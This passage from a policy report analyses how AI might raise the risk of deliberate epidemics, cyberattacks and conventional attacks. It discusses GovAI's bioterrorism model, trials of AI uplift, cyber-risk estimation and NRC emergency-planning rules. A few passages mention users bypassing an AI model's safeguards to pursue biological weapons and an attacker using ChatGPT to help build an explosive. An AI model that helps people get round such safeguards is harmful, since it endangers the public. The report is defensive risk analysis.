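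A disease that spread equally well and killed one in ten would cause about 13 times as many deaths, far outside the range. Past epidemics can't show how unlikely such an outcome is. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed their death tolls and found that a power law may fit the largest, but that curves under which extreme tolls are much rarer also fit. Most of the disagreement about biological misuse is over a person's chance of making such a pathogen with AI, which is a separate question.

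Cyberattacks have no inventory either, but accidents have shown that software can fail in many places at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, with no attacker involved. A planner who used that event as an upper bound would allow for failures at thousands of organisations on the same day, but would still be assuming that the people responsible want to repair the damage. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours and told its customers how to recover, while an attacker might target the backups, as the one in Amazon's case did.

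### When the neighbours need help too

An attack on many sites can defeat local plans even if no single site suffers more than its plan allows for, because these plans rely on help from elsewhere. Suppose six towns each have ten ambulances and keep four for everyday calls. Each can spare six, so the region has 36 for a major emergency. A gas release in one town requires 30.

| Towns hit on the same night | Ambulances needed | Ambulances available | Share of need met |
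|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 36 | All |
| 2 | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| 3 | 90 | 36 | 40% |
| 6 | 180 | 36 | 20% |

Each town's plan works if no other town has an emergency. If two towns have emergencies at the same time, the region is 24 ambulances short, even though neither release is larger than the towns planned for. If all six towns are hit, each has only its own six ambulances. More distant regions could send help, but it would arrive later, and a wide enough attack would affect them too.

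Planners who consider only independent accidents can reasonably ignore the lower rows, just as they can ignore core melts at two reactors in the same week. But accidents caused by the same storm or earthquake are not independent, so emergency managers also plan for regional disasters. The analyst argues that AI could let one person cause a regional disaster, provided that person can do the harm through a network.

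In Norway, one man bombed Oslo and then began shooting on Utøya the same day, while emergency services were still dealing with the bomb. He had to travel between the two sites and could only be in one place at a time. Someone who controls equipment remotely would not have to travel and could attack several places at once.

The six towns would be worse off if the attack also disrupted emergency services, which were among the targets of the 2025 extortion campaign. If a cyberattack on the dispatch system kept half the spare ambulances from reaching patients, the region would have 18 spare ambulances, and its plan would fail even for a release in a single town. An accident at the waterworks would coincide with a dispatch failure only by chance, but an attacker could cause both at once.

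So far, no public case shows one person using AI to cause physical harm at many sites at once. The campaigns against 17 organisations and 600 devices involved data theft and unauthorised access. Turning off a firewall is easier than causing a toxic release, which may require control of industrial equipment and the failure of mechanical safety devices that have no network connection. Towns can keep such releases difficult to cause by installing valves that close without a computer.

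### Guns and explosives

These scenarios may distract planners from more ordinary ones. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion article from September 2026, argues that terrorists and lone attackers are most likely to use AI to improve attacks with conventional weapons. Such attackers already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, but many attacks fail because of technical incompetence or poor logistics, which AI could help them overcome.

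The article offers some evidence that this has begun. The Islamic State group has given its supporters a guide to AI tools. Police described the bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 as the first known use of ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. Only the attacker died, so the case is evidence of intent and access more than of added harm.

To show how much knowledge matters, the article compares the Boston Marathon bombing, for which it counts five deaths, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. It attributes much of the 34-fold difference in deaths to knowledge, planning and logistics. But the Oklahoma City bomb was also far larger and took more material and time to prepare. Two brothers carried out the Boston attack, and the Oklahoma City bomber had help preparing. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about a person working alone, who would still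 have to obtain and move everything himself.

The article also accuses AI companies of neglecting conventional weapons in favour of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. That charge needs some qualification, because Anthropic's 2026 report on misuse includes conventional weapons among its seven areas of harm, and the company has also examined whether AI can do the expert work involved in finding targets and making weapons more precise. But this research does not by itself prevent misuse, and the article also calls for measures such as specialist staff and stronger limits on translating weapons manuals.

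If the article is right about the most likely attacks, most will be of a kind that hospitals and police already prepare for. The town would gain more from extra surgeons and blood supplies than from a plan for an AI-assisted saboteur. This favours the engineer, but the most likely attack may not add the most to expected harm. Suppose AI raises the average toll of 100 conventional attacks a year from five deaths to ten, adding 500 deaths a year. A one-in-2,000 annual chance of an epidemic that kills a million people adds the same expected number, so the choice between the two depends on whether the true chance of such an epidemic is anywhere near one in 2,000.

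## How likely an AI-assisted attack by one person is

To decide whether to worry more about one deliberate epidemic or a hundred bombings, planners need to know, among other things, how often someone would manage to cause such an epidemic. The safety engineer's bound doesn't provide that frequency, because it covers only the size of a release. US agencies have mostly declined to estimate how often deliberate acts will happen.

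Researchers who study AI risk have begun to publish estimates of how likely an attack is, because AI may change the frequency of attacks more than their size. Developers already test whether their systems can help with hacking or dangerous biology, but predicting how many more attacks to expect also requires estimating how many people would use that help, and for what.

### A model of deliberate epidemics

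Luca Righetti of GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, made such an estimate for epidemics in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). He considers individuals and groups of up to five people who build a virus without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, and counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He leaves out larger groups, states and non-contagious agents, so he regards his figures as more of a lower limit on the biological risk from AI.

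The model multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money to equip a laboratory;
- the share of them who could build a known virus if nobody interfered;
- the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police;
- the share who would actually try in a given year, by putting in at least a month of work;
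- the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic;
- the number of people such an epidemic kills.

Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups of people. His central values without further help from AI are:

| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
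| Could build a known virus | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Would also overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

For all three groups, he puts the chance of an epidemic after a release at about 20 percent and the average death toll at 2.5 million. To get the 20 percent, he judges that there is a 40 percent chance that a known virus could cause an epidemic today, a 50 percent chance that the attacker picks the right one, and an 80 percent chance that it then spreads. These multiply to 16 percent, which he rounds up.

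Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could build and release a known virus, and that the chance of an epidemic is 0.15 percent (one in 670) per year. His 90 percent interval runs from 0.02 percent (one in 5,000) to 1.4 percent (one in 71). He puts expected deaths at 2,000 per year, with an interval from 146 to 35,000.

### If AI passes two thresholds

Righetti then asks what would happen if AI systems passed two tests and nobody added safeguards. AI passes the first if a randomised trial finds that it raises the share of science graduates who can build a virus in a laboratory within three months by ten percentage points, for example from 1 to 11 percent. It passes the second if it helps graduates write an attack plan that a panel of national security judges scores at seven out of nine on average. In an earlier study, three-person teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

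He raises the laboratory success rate to 11 percent for graduates, 40 percent for biologists and 1 percent for everyone else. He also doubles the share of graduates and others who would try, because people may be more willing to try once they believe it can work. The number of capable people rises elevenfold to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold to 1.05 percent (interval 0.15 to 12.75 percent). Expected deaths rise to 14,000 per year (interval about 1,200 to 305,000).

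The chance of an epidemic rises less than the number of capable people because most of the newcomers belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. Multiplying his central values gives the number of attacks by capable people that each group would contribute:

| Attacks per 1,000 years | Without further AI help | AI past both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 6.0 | 12.1 |
| Graduates | 1.6 | 34.3 |
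| Everyone else | 0.5 | 10.4 |
| Total | 8.1 | 56.8 |

Biologists account for about three-quarters of the attacks without AI help, but only about a fifth with it. Background checks on laboratory staff, like those at Livermore, therefore target the most likely source of an attack today but would miss most of the attackers AI might add.

The 1.1 percent estimate also depends on people's willingness to try doubling. If AI improved their skills but left their willingness unchanged, the same multiplication would give a 0.7 percent annual chance of an epidemic. Almost half of the increase therefore comes from an assumption about motives that no test of an AI system can check.

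Righetti also considers a third threshold, at which AI helps to identify a virus likely to cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19. For this threshold, he raises the average death toll to 10 million and the chance that a release becomes an epidemic to 30 percent. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only slightly, to 1.3 percent, but expected deaths rise to 52,000 per year.

### Two problems with the tables

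Righetti labels the third row of his summary tables as the share of people who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped". Read literally, the row would mean that biologists fail more often than anyone else, and that over 300,000 people could carry out an attack, not 89,000. The label is wrong. In the table where he derives the figures, he calls them success rates and multiplies by them, so that 33,000 biologists who could build a virus become about 22,000 who could also use it. He gives biologists the higher figure because they can offer more believable reasons for what they buy. His instructions to reviewers also treat the quantity as a chance of success. (His tables differ slightly on its value, with 33 percent in one place and 26 percent in another for the two less expert groups.)

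The second problem is that the central values don't seem to multiply to the published result. They give a 0.16 percent annual chance of an epidemic, close to Righetti's 0.15 percent. Multiplying this chance by 2.5 million deaths gives about 4,000 expected deaths per year, twice his figure.

The likely explanation is that he reported the median of 100,000 simulations instead of multiplying central values. Each simulation drew a value for every quantity from its range and multiplied those values. His range for the death toll runs from 100,000 to 10 million, on a log-normal curve with a long tail of very deadly epidemics. The tail raises the average to about 2.7 million, close to the 2.5 million in the table, but the median is only 1 million (the square root of 100,000 × 10 million). A typical simulation therefore used a toll nearer 1 million, and 0.15 percent of that is 1,500, much closer to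 the published 2,000.

The difference matters because weighing the deaths against the cost of preventing them requires the average. If the simulated results also follow a log-normal curve, Righetti's intervals imply averages of about 8,000 deaths per year without further AI help and 58,000 with it, roughly four times the figures he reports. Most of the average comes from a small share of simulations in which several quantities were high at once.

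### The eleven reviewers

Righetti asked six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) to replace his numbers with their own. The table gives each group's middle estimate, with the 90 percent interval in brackets.

| | Without further AI help | AI past both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
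| All eleven reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| The six specialists | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| All eleven reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |
| The six specialists | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

The reviewers as a group expected AI to add somewhat less risk than Righetti did. One wrote that it would be too speculative to assume AI makes people more willing to attack, and two others made a similar point. Another did not expect AI to solve the technical problems that a person working alone would face. But one reviewer thought AI might speed up biological threats even more than other people expect.

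The close agreement between the middle estimates is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered, and his numbers may have influenced theirs. The reviewers also differed widely on several quantities, with one reviewer's whole interval lying above another's. A separate survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters, who answered without seeing his estimates, is better evidence of independent agreement. Their median answers to the most comparable questions were 0.3 percent per year, rising to about 2 percent with AI, though Righetti suspects their figures include epidemics from laboratory accidents.

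### The numbers with the least evidence

The share of people who would try is the hardest quantity to estimate. Righetti compares it with other recorded violence. He derives a rate of about 0.01 attempts per million graduates per year from databases of people who sought unconventional weapons. He also counts 32 plots to assassinate American presidents since the Second World War, which he converts in his main text to about 0.1 per million people per year.

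That second figure appears to be a mistake. In his appendix, Righetti calculates one plot per 400 million adults per year, or 0.0025 per million. The appendix is right, because 175 million adults over about 75 years make 13 billion person-years, or 400 million for each of the 32 plots. His central value for graduates, 0.03 per million, is therefore higher than both comparisons suggest.

Public records also miss some attempts. Police may stop a plot without publicising it, and a person who gives up leaves no trace. For one well-known poison, public records suggest about one incident every three years in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Motives also change. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five per year to more than 15 during the 2010s, so an average over several decades may be a poor guide to the next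 few years.

Specialists disagree almost as much about how hard it is to build a virus. Some of those Righetti interviewed thought even a biologist with a PhD would struggle outside her specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online courses. Persistence is part of the difficulty, and Righetti estimates that of the people willing to spend a month on an attack, only 32 percent would continue for three months and 8 percent for a year. In the larger survey, the median respondent gave science graduates a 0.8 percent chance of success after three months and 7 percent after a year.

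By these estimates, most novices give up long before they have a reasonable chance of success, so an AI system would raise the likelihood of an attack most by saving time. If it cut a year's work to three months, four times as many of those who started would still be working at the end. An AI system that only helped people who were prepared to spend a year would raise the likelihood much less.

### A trial with novices

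Experiments can measure laboratory success more directly than the other factors that affect how likely an attack is. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial with 153 novices, some of whom could use AI systems from mid-2025 while the others worked without them. On the main measure of laboratory success, four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6 percent).

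A difference of one person is no evidence that AI made the novices do worse, and the trial was too small to rule out a useful amount of help. A standard 95 percent interval for AI's effect on the success rate runs from a drop of about ten percentage points to a rise of about seven. If AI had doubled the success rate, a trial this size would have failed to detect it about seven times in ten.

The interval still excludes an improvement of ten percentage points, which is Righetti's laboratory threshold. The comparison is rough because he specified a three-month trial in which science graduates work through the whole process. On this evidence, the AI systems of mid-2025 probably had not reached the level at which he expects the risk to rise sevenfold.

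The trial cannot show whether later systems have reached it. Developers have released much more capable models since mid-2025, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early October 2026. A trial takes months to run and analyse, so its results will usually describe models that developers have already replaced.

Trials with novices also don't measure several of Righetti's other quantities. They don't show how much AI helps a trained biologist or whether it helps anyone avoid the police. A supervised laboratory study of volunteers also can't show how many people would want to cause an epidemic.

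### A method for cyberattacks

Cyberattacks happen often enough to give analysts much more evidence. Murray and colleagues, whose four-part calculation separates attackers, attempts, success and damage, propose six steps for estimating what AI adds:

1. Choose a manageable set of scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into the four quantities, and divide the chance of success into the stages an attacker must complete.
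3. Estimate every quantity for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as scores on standard tests of AI systems, that may predict how much AI helps.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if an AI system reached a given score.
6. Combine the answers by simulation to get a range for the total harm.

The experts first answer separately, each giving a most likely value and a range. They then discuss their differences and answer again. The result might be that if a model scores above a certain level, analysts are 90 percent confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion per year. A regulator could compare this estimate with a limit on acceptable damage, which she can't do with a test score alone.

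Invented figures for an attack on the waterworks' billing computers show how the stages matter. Suppose that an attacker has to get in, spread through the network, disable the backups and lock the files:

| | Without AI | AI at a given test score |
|---|---|---|
| Gets in | 40% | 50% |
| Spreads | 50% | 60% |
| Disables the backups | 50% | 60% |
| Locks the files | 80% | 90% |
| Completes all four stages | 8% | 16.2% |
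| Attackers | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts by each per year | 3 | 4 |
| Damage from each success | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected damage per year | $24 million | $97 million |

The chance of completing the attack doubles, even though the chance of success at each stage rises by no more than ten percentage points. The damage estimate also depends heavily on the number of attackers. If one expert expects AI to raise that number to 110 and another expects 400, their damage estimates are $71 million and $259 million.

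In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They took their baseline from security firms' data, past cases and expert review, and used two collections of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators. In seven of the nine scenarios, they estimated more expected harm with the best AI systems available at the time than without AI. They estimated a further large increase for systems that could reliably complete every task in both collections.

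AI increased the number of attackers and attempts in some scenarios and the chance of success or the damage in others, so none of these four quantities was the main source of the extra harm. It also did not consistently help amateurs more than professionals, so a threat model that covers only unskilled people using AI for advice could miss some of the added risk.

A panel of nine cybersecurity specialists estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios. To cover all the scenarios, Murray and colleagues asked AI models to simulate experts, and one human specialist checked for implausible answers. The simulated experts roughly matched the human panel on the chances of success, but often predicted smaller increases in the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. The human experts disagreed most about those same quantities, and they disagreed more as the tasks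 in the test became harder.

The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. Their finding that AI increases expected harm in most scenarios is more reliable than any dollar figure, though anyone who distrusts simulated experts has reason to doubt it too.

### The objection that attackers are not random events

Some specialists think these calculations use the wrong kind of probability, because an attacker may act in response to a precaution and a machine does not. Moving a spare pump to another building, for example, may change what an attacker does, but it doesn't cause the main pump to fail.

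In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the National Research Council criticised the department's method for ranking biological threats. The department had used event trees, the branching diagrams that engineers use for accidents, and had given terrorists' decisions fixed probabilities, as if they were equipment failures. The council wanted analysts to treat terrorists as intelligent opponents and work out which choices would best serve their aims, given what they see defenders doing.

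Suppose that an attack on the waterworks would cause 100 units of harm and an attack on a nearby fuel depot would cause 80. Experts estimate a 90 percent chance that an attacker will choose the waterworks over the depot, and the town can afford to protect only one site completely. If those odds stay fixed, protecting the waterworks cuts the expected harm of an attack from 98 units to 8. But if the attacker sees the new guards and attacks the depot instead, the harm is 80 units.

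Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox added a second argument in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysis* (2011). They pointed out that an attacker may know things the analyst doesn't, so even an unbiased, well-trained expert can give a probability that misleads the defender. Suppose the alarm on the waterworks gate is out of order 5 percent of the time. An engineer who knows this may fairly conclude that an intruder has a 5 percent chance of getting past it, but an intruder who checks first and enters only when the alarm is out of order will get past it every time. Brown and Cox recommended choosing defences that work acceptably across many possible attacker beliefs, instead of the defence that looks best under one set of probabilities.

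Both arguments apply to the estimates for AI. Righetti manually adjusts people's willingness to attack and says future work could formally link it to their chance of success. That link could matter more than either quantity alone. In his model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 per year if only graduates' laboratory success rises to 10 percent, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 per year.

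His model also covers only one kind of attack. If safeguards made viruses harder to build, some would-be attackers might turn to explosives, and the safeguards would then prevent less harm than they do in his model. The benefit would probably still be large, because explosives can't spread from person to person as a virus can.

The objection about fixed probabilities is weaker for a whole population than for one plot. Murderers make choices too, yet the number of murders in a large country changes slowly enough for officials to plan around it. Righetti estimates a rate across 220 million people, most of whom will never see the defences he has in mind. But nobody has yet caused the kind of epidemic he models, so there are no past cases to count, as there are with murder. He also notes that two specialists used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached very different conclusions.

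### The case for estimating anyway

People who still favour numbers reply that a developer that releases a model, or a government that allows it, has in effect judged the added risk acceptable, even if it never says so. Murray and colleagues argue that a statement such as "AI significantly increases the risk" is hard to prove wrong, whereas a number lets experts find exactly where they disagree. For example, a critic can accept everything in Righetti's estimate except the doubled willingness to attack, and see how much of the increase in risk remains.

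They also argue that numbers make it easier to learn from errors. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the actual damage doesn't change, analysts know they have to revise the model. This argument is strong for cyberattacks, which produce new data every year, but weak for epidemics. Thirty years without a deliberate epidemic would be 96 percent likely at Righetti's lower central estimate of 0.15 percent per year and 74 percent likely at 1 percent, so going that long without one would hardly help anyone choose between the two rates.

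American regulators require that aircraft failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues cite this as an example of the thresholds that can be set when risk is expressed in numbers. Manufacturers can estimate failure rates by testing parts and combining the results. The likelihood of an attack by one person can't be estimated this way, because nobody can test a million people to see which of them would attack.

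Righetti takes a middle position. He keeps his model simple enough for readers to change, gives the arguments for and against each value, and presents the result as one input to a decision. This addresses the criticism of false precision better than it addresses the council's point about intelligent opponents, which would need a different model to resolve.

### Decisions that survive the uncertainty

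Some decisions are the same whether planners use the low or the high end of the intervals. The low end of Righetti's interval without further AI help, 0.02 percent, is 200 times the Department of Energy's one-in-a-million screening threshold. The department wrote its threshold for single facilities and Righetti estimates a worldwide rate, but the comparison is still useful because an epidemic can reach a town from anywhere, unlike a gas release, which affects only the town where it happens. National planners therefore have no good reason to drop the scenario as too rare, even if his estimate is a hundred times too high.

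Cheap safeguards can also be worth their cost, even at the low end of the estimated harm. Righetti values the harm that AI would add after passing the first two thresholds at about $100 billion per year, with a range from $10 billion to $1 trillion. At the bottom of that range, a safeguard that prevented a tenth of the harm would be worth $1 billion per year. Filtering dangerous material out of training data, or blocking dangerous requests, could be justified if it worked that well and cost less than that. Righetti recommends such targeted measures and compares them with fitting seat belts instead of banning cars.

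It is harder to decide whether an expensive restriction is worthwhile. One that cost $20 billion per year and prevented half the added harm would be worth $50 billion at his central estimate, but only $5 billion at the bottom of the range. Officials might disagree about it only because they hold different views on how many people would try to cause an epidemic, and another laboratory trial wouldn't settle that.

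It is also unclear whether bombings or epidemics are the greater threat. In the earlier example, the two were equal if an epidemic killed a million people about once in 2,000 years. About half of the epidemics in Righetti's model kill at least that many, which gives roughly one such epidemic every 1,300 years without further AI help. His interval is wide enough that either threat could be greater, so a planner who can afford it would do better to prepare for both than to rank them.

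These estimates are least useful for deciding how many hospital beds a town needs. Righetti's estimates of the death toll vary by a factor of 100, and a hospital can't use an annual chance of 1 percent to predict which year the patients will arrive. The hospital would do better to plan for a chosen number of patients and find out how quickly it could make room for more.

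## Whether existing emergency plans would work against a deliberate attack

A plan can be the right size and still fail if the person who caused the emergency is trying to make it worse. At the waterworks, the accident plan tells staff to leave the building when the gas alarm sounds and gather at the front gate, where a supervisor counts them. This makes sense after a pipe bursts, but if an armed man is near the gate, staff who follow the plan will walk towards him. They may include the only people who can close the valves by hand.

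The safety engineer can therefore estimate the size of the gas cloud correctly but still misjudge whether the town's plan would work. American nuclear regulators have faced the same problem since September 2001.

### The 2005 bulletin

The NRC had already decided, in SECY-03-0165, to keep its planning basis. On 18 July 2005 it sent every operating plant a bulletin, *Emergency Preparedness and Response Actions for Security-Based Events*, asking how staff would carry out the emergency plan during an attack. The NRC stood by its upper limit on the size of the radioactive release, but warned that an attack might leave the plant in a very different condition from the one staff usually practised for.

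An Alert is the second lowest of the NRC's four emergency classes. At an Alert or above, workers normally assemble, managers account for them, some people leave the site and emergency teams go to their control centres. The NRC said that other actions might be more appropriate in a terrorist attack, particularly one with an aircraft. Workers gathered in one building could all be hurt at once, and those crossing the site could meet the attackers.

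This also affects the public, because the plant needs those workers to restore cooling before the fuel melts. Core physics determines how long they have. If the operators are injured or hiding, a failure they would normally repair may end in a melted core. A release would be more likely, but no larger than the planning basis allows for.

Some plants had decided not to call in parts of their emergency organisation until guards had secured the site. The commission thought it better to call these staff in at once and send them to another nearby building equipped for the purpose, so they could start work as soon as the site was safe. It also wanted plants to report an attack within about 15 minutes instead of an hour.

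An attack can sometimes give more warning than an accident, because the police or an intelligence agency may learn of the plot beforehand. The NRC suggested that nuclear plants could use such information to declare an emergency before any damage occurred.

The commission did less about the plans for people living nearby. In January 2005, Reyes proposed that plants consider protecting the public at an earlier stage of an attack, for example by telling people within two miles to stay indoors and evacuating schools and parks. In July, the commission said nothing in the bulletin indicated a need for additional or earlier measures to protect people from radiation. It asked the plants for information but did not order any changes.

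### The objection from three states

In a white paper from about autumn 2005, *Impact of Nuclear Regulatory Commission Emergency Preparedness Security Enhancements*, the emergency management agencies of Massachusetts, New Hampshire and Vermont agreed that emergency plans needed another look after September 2001. But they argued that the planning assumption itself "must be expanded" to cover attacks, and objected that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had consulted them only after writing its guidance.

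State plans were based on the condition of the reactor and the chance that radiation would escape. The bulletin gave a new example of when to declare an Alert: a confirmed warning of an airliner attack less than 30 minutes away. The reactor might still be working normally at that point, but state and local agencies would have to mobilise, possibly around several plants at once, and deal with a crash wherever the aircraft came down.

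The agencies also worried about overreacting. They expected guards to end many security incidents quickly, but possibly after the state had already mobilised for a radiation emergency. Police and homeland security officials would need to be involved from the lowest class of emergency, though the states' radiation plans and training did not yet formally include them.

All of this is consistent with the commission's bound, because the three agencies did not claim that an attack would release more radiation. They objected that the planning basis described only a release, while an attack would make other demands on the same people at the same time. Suppose the town with the waterworks has 12 police officers on duty. The gas plan needs eight to close roads and warn residents, and responding to an armed intruder would take ten. The town can cope with either event alone, but if an armed intruder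 releases the gas, it needs 18 officers.

### The 2011 rule and its exercises

The commission later acknowledged much of this. NRC's *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011) made many of the bulletin's measures compulsory, because voluntary measures might vary between plants or lapse. It notes that local police may have both evacuation and armed duties during an attack, and that federal reviews of every nuclear site often found gaps in the resources of outside agencies. Before 2002, some plants also relied on their own security personnel to carry out parts of the emergency plan, although an attack would probably keep many of them busy elsewhere.

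Staff had already missed tasks during accidents because they had too many duties. During a fire at one plant in April 1991, the staff on shift were so busy that they failed to notify some key emergency personnel.

Under the rule, plants must check that the emergency duties of staff on shift do not conflict. They must have an alternative base that people can reach during an attack, and state what help they expect from outside agencies. They must also protect workers on the site, but the commission lets each plant choose how. Its examples include moving people out of buildings that attackers might target and accounting for them after the attack.

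The NRC also found that emergency exercises had become predictable. In almost every one, the emergency moved up through the classes in order, and staff were not allowed to fix the problem before radiation escaped. The release began after the plant declared the highest class of emergency and stopped before the exercise ended. Staff who had practised this sequence for years might expect a real emergency to follow it.

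Plants hold these exercises every two years. Over each eight-year cycle, the exercises must now include an attack, an event with little or no release, and an emergency that starts severe or quickly becomes severe. They must also include the procedures for responding to the loss of a large part of the plant to fire or explosion. Plants already operating had until the end of 2015 to hold their first exercise with an attack.

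The commission first proposed a six-year cycle and a minimum frequency for attack scenarios. It dropped the minimum and lengthened the cycle after commenters asked for more flexibility. That flexibility also makes the exercises harder to predict, but it means a plant could include an attack in the first exercise of one cycle and not again until the last exercise of the next, 14 years later, when many of the people who took part in the first would have left.

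The exercises also leave out some of the difficulty of a real attack. The commission keeps them separate from the mock attacks that test the guards, partly because combining the two would be complicated and would involve protected security information. It also considers the response "essentially serial", meaning the guards deal with the attackers before the emergency teams deal with the damage. Yet its list of challenges includes starting the emergency response while an attack is still going on. At the waterworks, someone may have to close a valve before the police have finished searching the building.

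The definition of hostile action creates a greater gap for AI misuse. It centres on violent force, such as guns, explosives and vehicles, although it allows for other acts. A plant could apparently meet the requirement by simulating an armed assault, without ever practising for an intruder who reaches its computers over a network. In that kind of attack, operators might be looking at false readings, and police would have no one to confront at the gate.

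Some of the rule's other measures help whatever the cause. Warning sirens had failed because of storms, power cuts and faulty signals, so the commission required a backup way to alert the public. The backup would be just as useful if an attacker disabled the sirens, as long as he could not disable the backup too.

It is hard to say how much the 2011 rule reduces the harm from an attack because, as the NRC explains, risk calculations do not normally quantify emergency response. The NRC also described the new measures as improvements to a system that already gave adequate protection, so it did not concede that the old plans would have failed.

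The requirements may change again, because in 2026 the NRC proposed letting all types of reactor use performance-based emergency planning. Under that approach, a regulator sets the results a plant must achieve and gives it more freedom over the methods. How well this would work against an attacker would depend on whether the required results include coping with an attack.

### Keeping the response plan and modelling the attacker separately

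The commission combines one response plan with a separate threat model for prevention, which puts it between the engineer and the analyst. The reasoning is that evacuation and medical care depend mostly on what has escaped, while guards, locks and background checks depend on who might try to release it.

The bulletin and the 2011 rule show that the two tasks overlap, because an attacker can also interfere with the response. The town could therefore test each step of its accident plan against the attackers in its threat model, and change only the steps that fail.

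| Step in the accident plan | What could go wrong in an attack | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Staff gather at the front gate | The attacker is there | Staff shelter in locked rooms and report by radio |
| Police close the roads | The waterworks needs the police | Highway crews close the roads |
| Operators rely on the gas readings | The attacker has altered them | Staff carry separate hand-held detectors |
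| Sirens warn residents | The attacker has disabled them | The town also sends phone and radio alerts |

This approach leaves the shelters, evacuation routes and hospital arrangements as they are. It addresses the engineer's complaint that separate plans would repeat one another, and it lets the analyst show where intent matters. A few threat models are enough, because many different attackers would defeat the plan at the same steps.

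Security teams and emergency planners may interfere with each other's work. The NRC describes a plant where concrete barriers installed for security blocked a road that the emergency plan needed for evacuating the site. A security team could make the same mistake at the waterworks by locking a gate that the fire brigade uses.

The approach also depends on maintaining both plant security and emergency plans. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the NRC's proposed security rules would weaken plants' defences. If so, the public would depend more on emergency plans, whose basis the commission has not changed.

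AI misuse may also require responses that no accident plan contains. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) considered a case in which users bypass a public AI model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They noted that the US government's National Preparedness Report did not mention AI risks, and called for formal plans for specific AI scenarios, with regular drills.

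Doctors would treat the patients much the same way whether or not the attacker had used AI. But officials would also need to find out which model the attacker had used and stop other people from using it the same way. Pandemic planners have no reason to specify who would contact the developer, or what the government could do if anyone could download the model. A town could leave this to national officials and keep its own plan, but the national plan would need to cover these steps.

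### A plan for the right kind of emergency

A plan can anticipate the right kind of emergency and still suit it poorly, even when nobody is trying to defeat the plan. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study by a small team at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, gives Britain's pandemic preparations as an example. An influenza pandemic was at the top of the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not allow for the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms.

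To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that each infected person infects three others and that the plan is to isolate people as soon as they fall ill. If isolation works perfectly, only people without symptoms pass the disease on.

| Share of infections that come from people without symptoms | New infections per case after isolation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | The outbreak dies out |
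| 50% | 1.5 | Each round of infection is 50% larger than the last |

In the second case, there would be about 58 times as many new infections after ten rounds (1.5^10), even though officials had carried out the plan without a mistake. They would need other measures, such as testing people who feel well.

Mengesha and colleagues conclude that the failure to anticipate this kind of spread made the British response ineffective. That attributes too much to one cause, because a government can also respond badly by acting late. Some preparations for influenza, such as finding extra hospital beds, are useful in any pandemic. But the example still weakens the claim that having a pandemic plan is enough to prepare for a biological attack.

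Britain does not necessarily need a special plan for pandemics caused with AI. A disease could spread without symptoms whether it arose naturally, escaped in a laboratory accident or was released deliberately, so planners could prepare for a wider range of diseases in the existing plan. Mengesha and colleagues report that a later review of the government's risk assessment recommended a wider range of scenarios. The threat model would help planners choose that range, since an attacker could use a disease other than the one planners consider most likely.

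### What national risk lists include

Governments use national risk lists to help decide which emergencies to prepare for, so a risk left off the list may never get a plan. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks that officials judge to have less than a one in 100,000 chance of happening per year. Their sources for these limits date from 2018 and 2021, so the government may have changed the limits since.

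The second limit is a screening threshold. The GovAI estimate for a deliberate epidemic anywhere in the world is well above the threshold, but officials would have to accept this estimate or a similar one before they could apply it.

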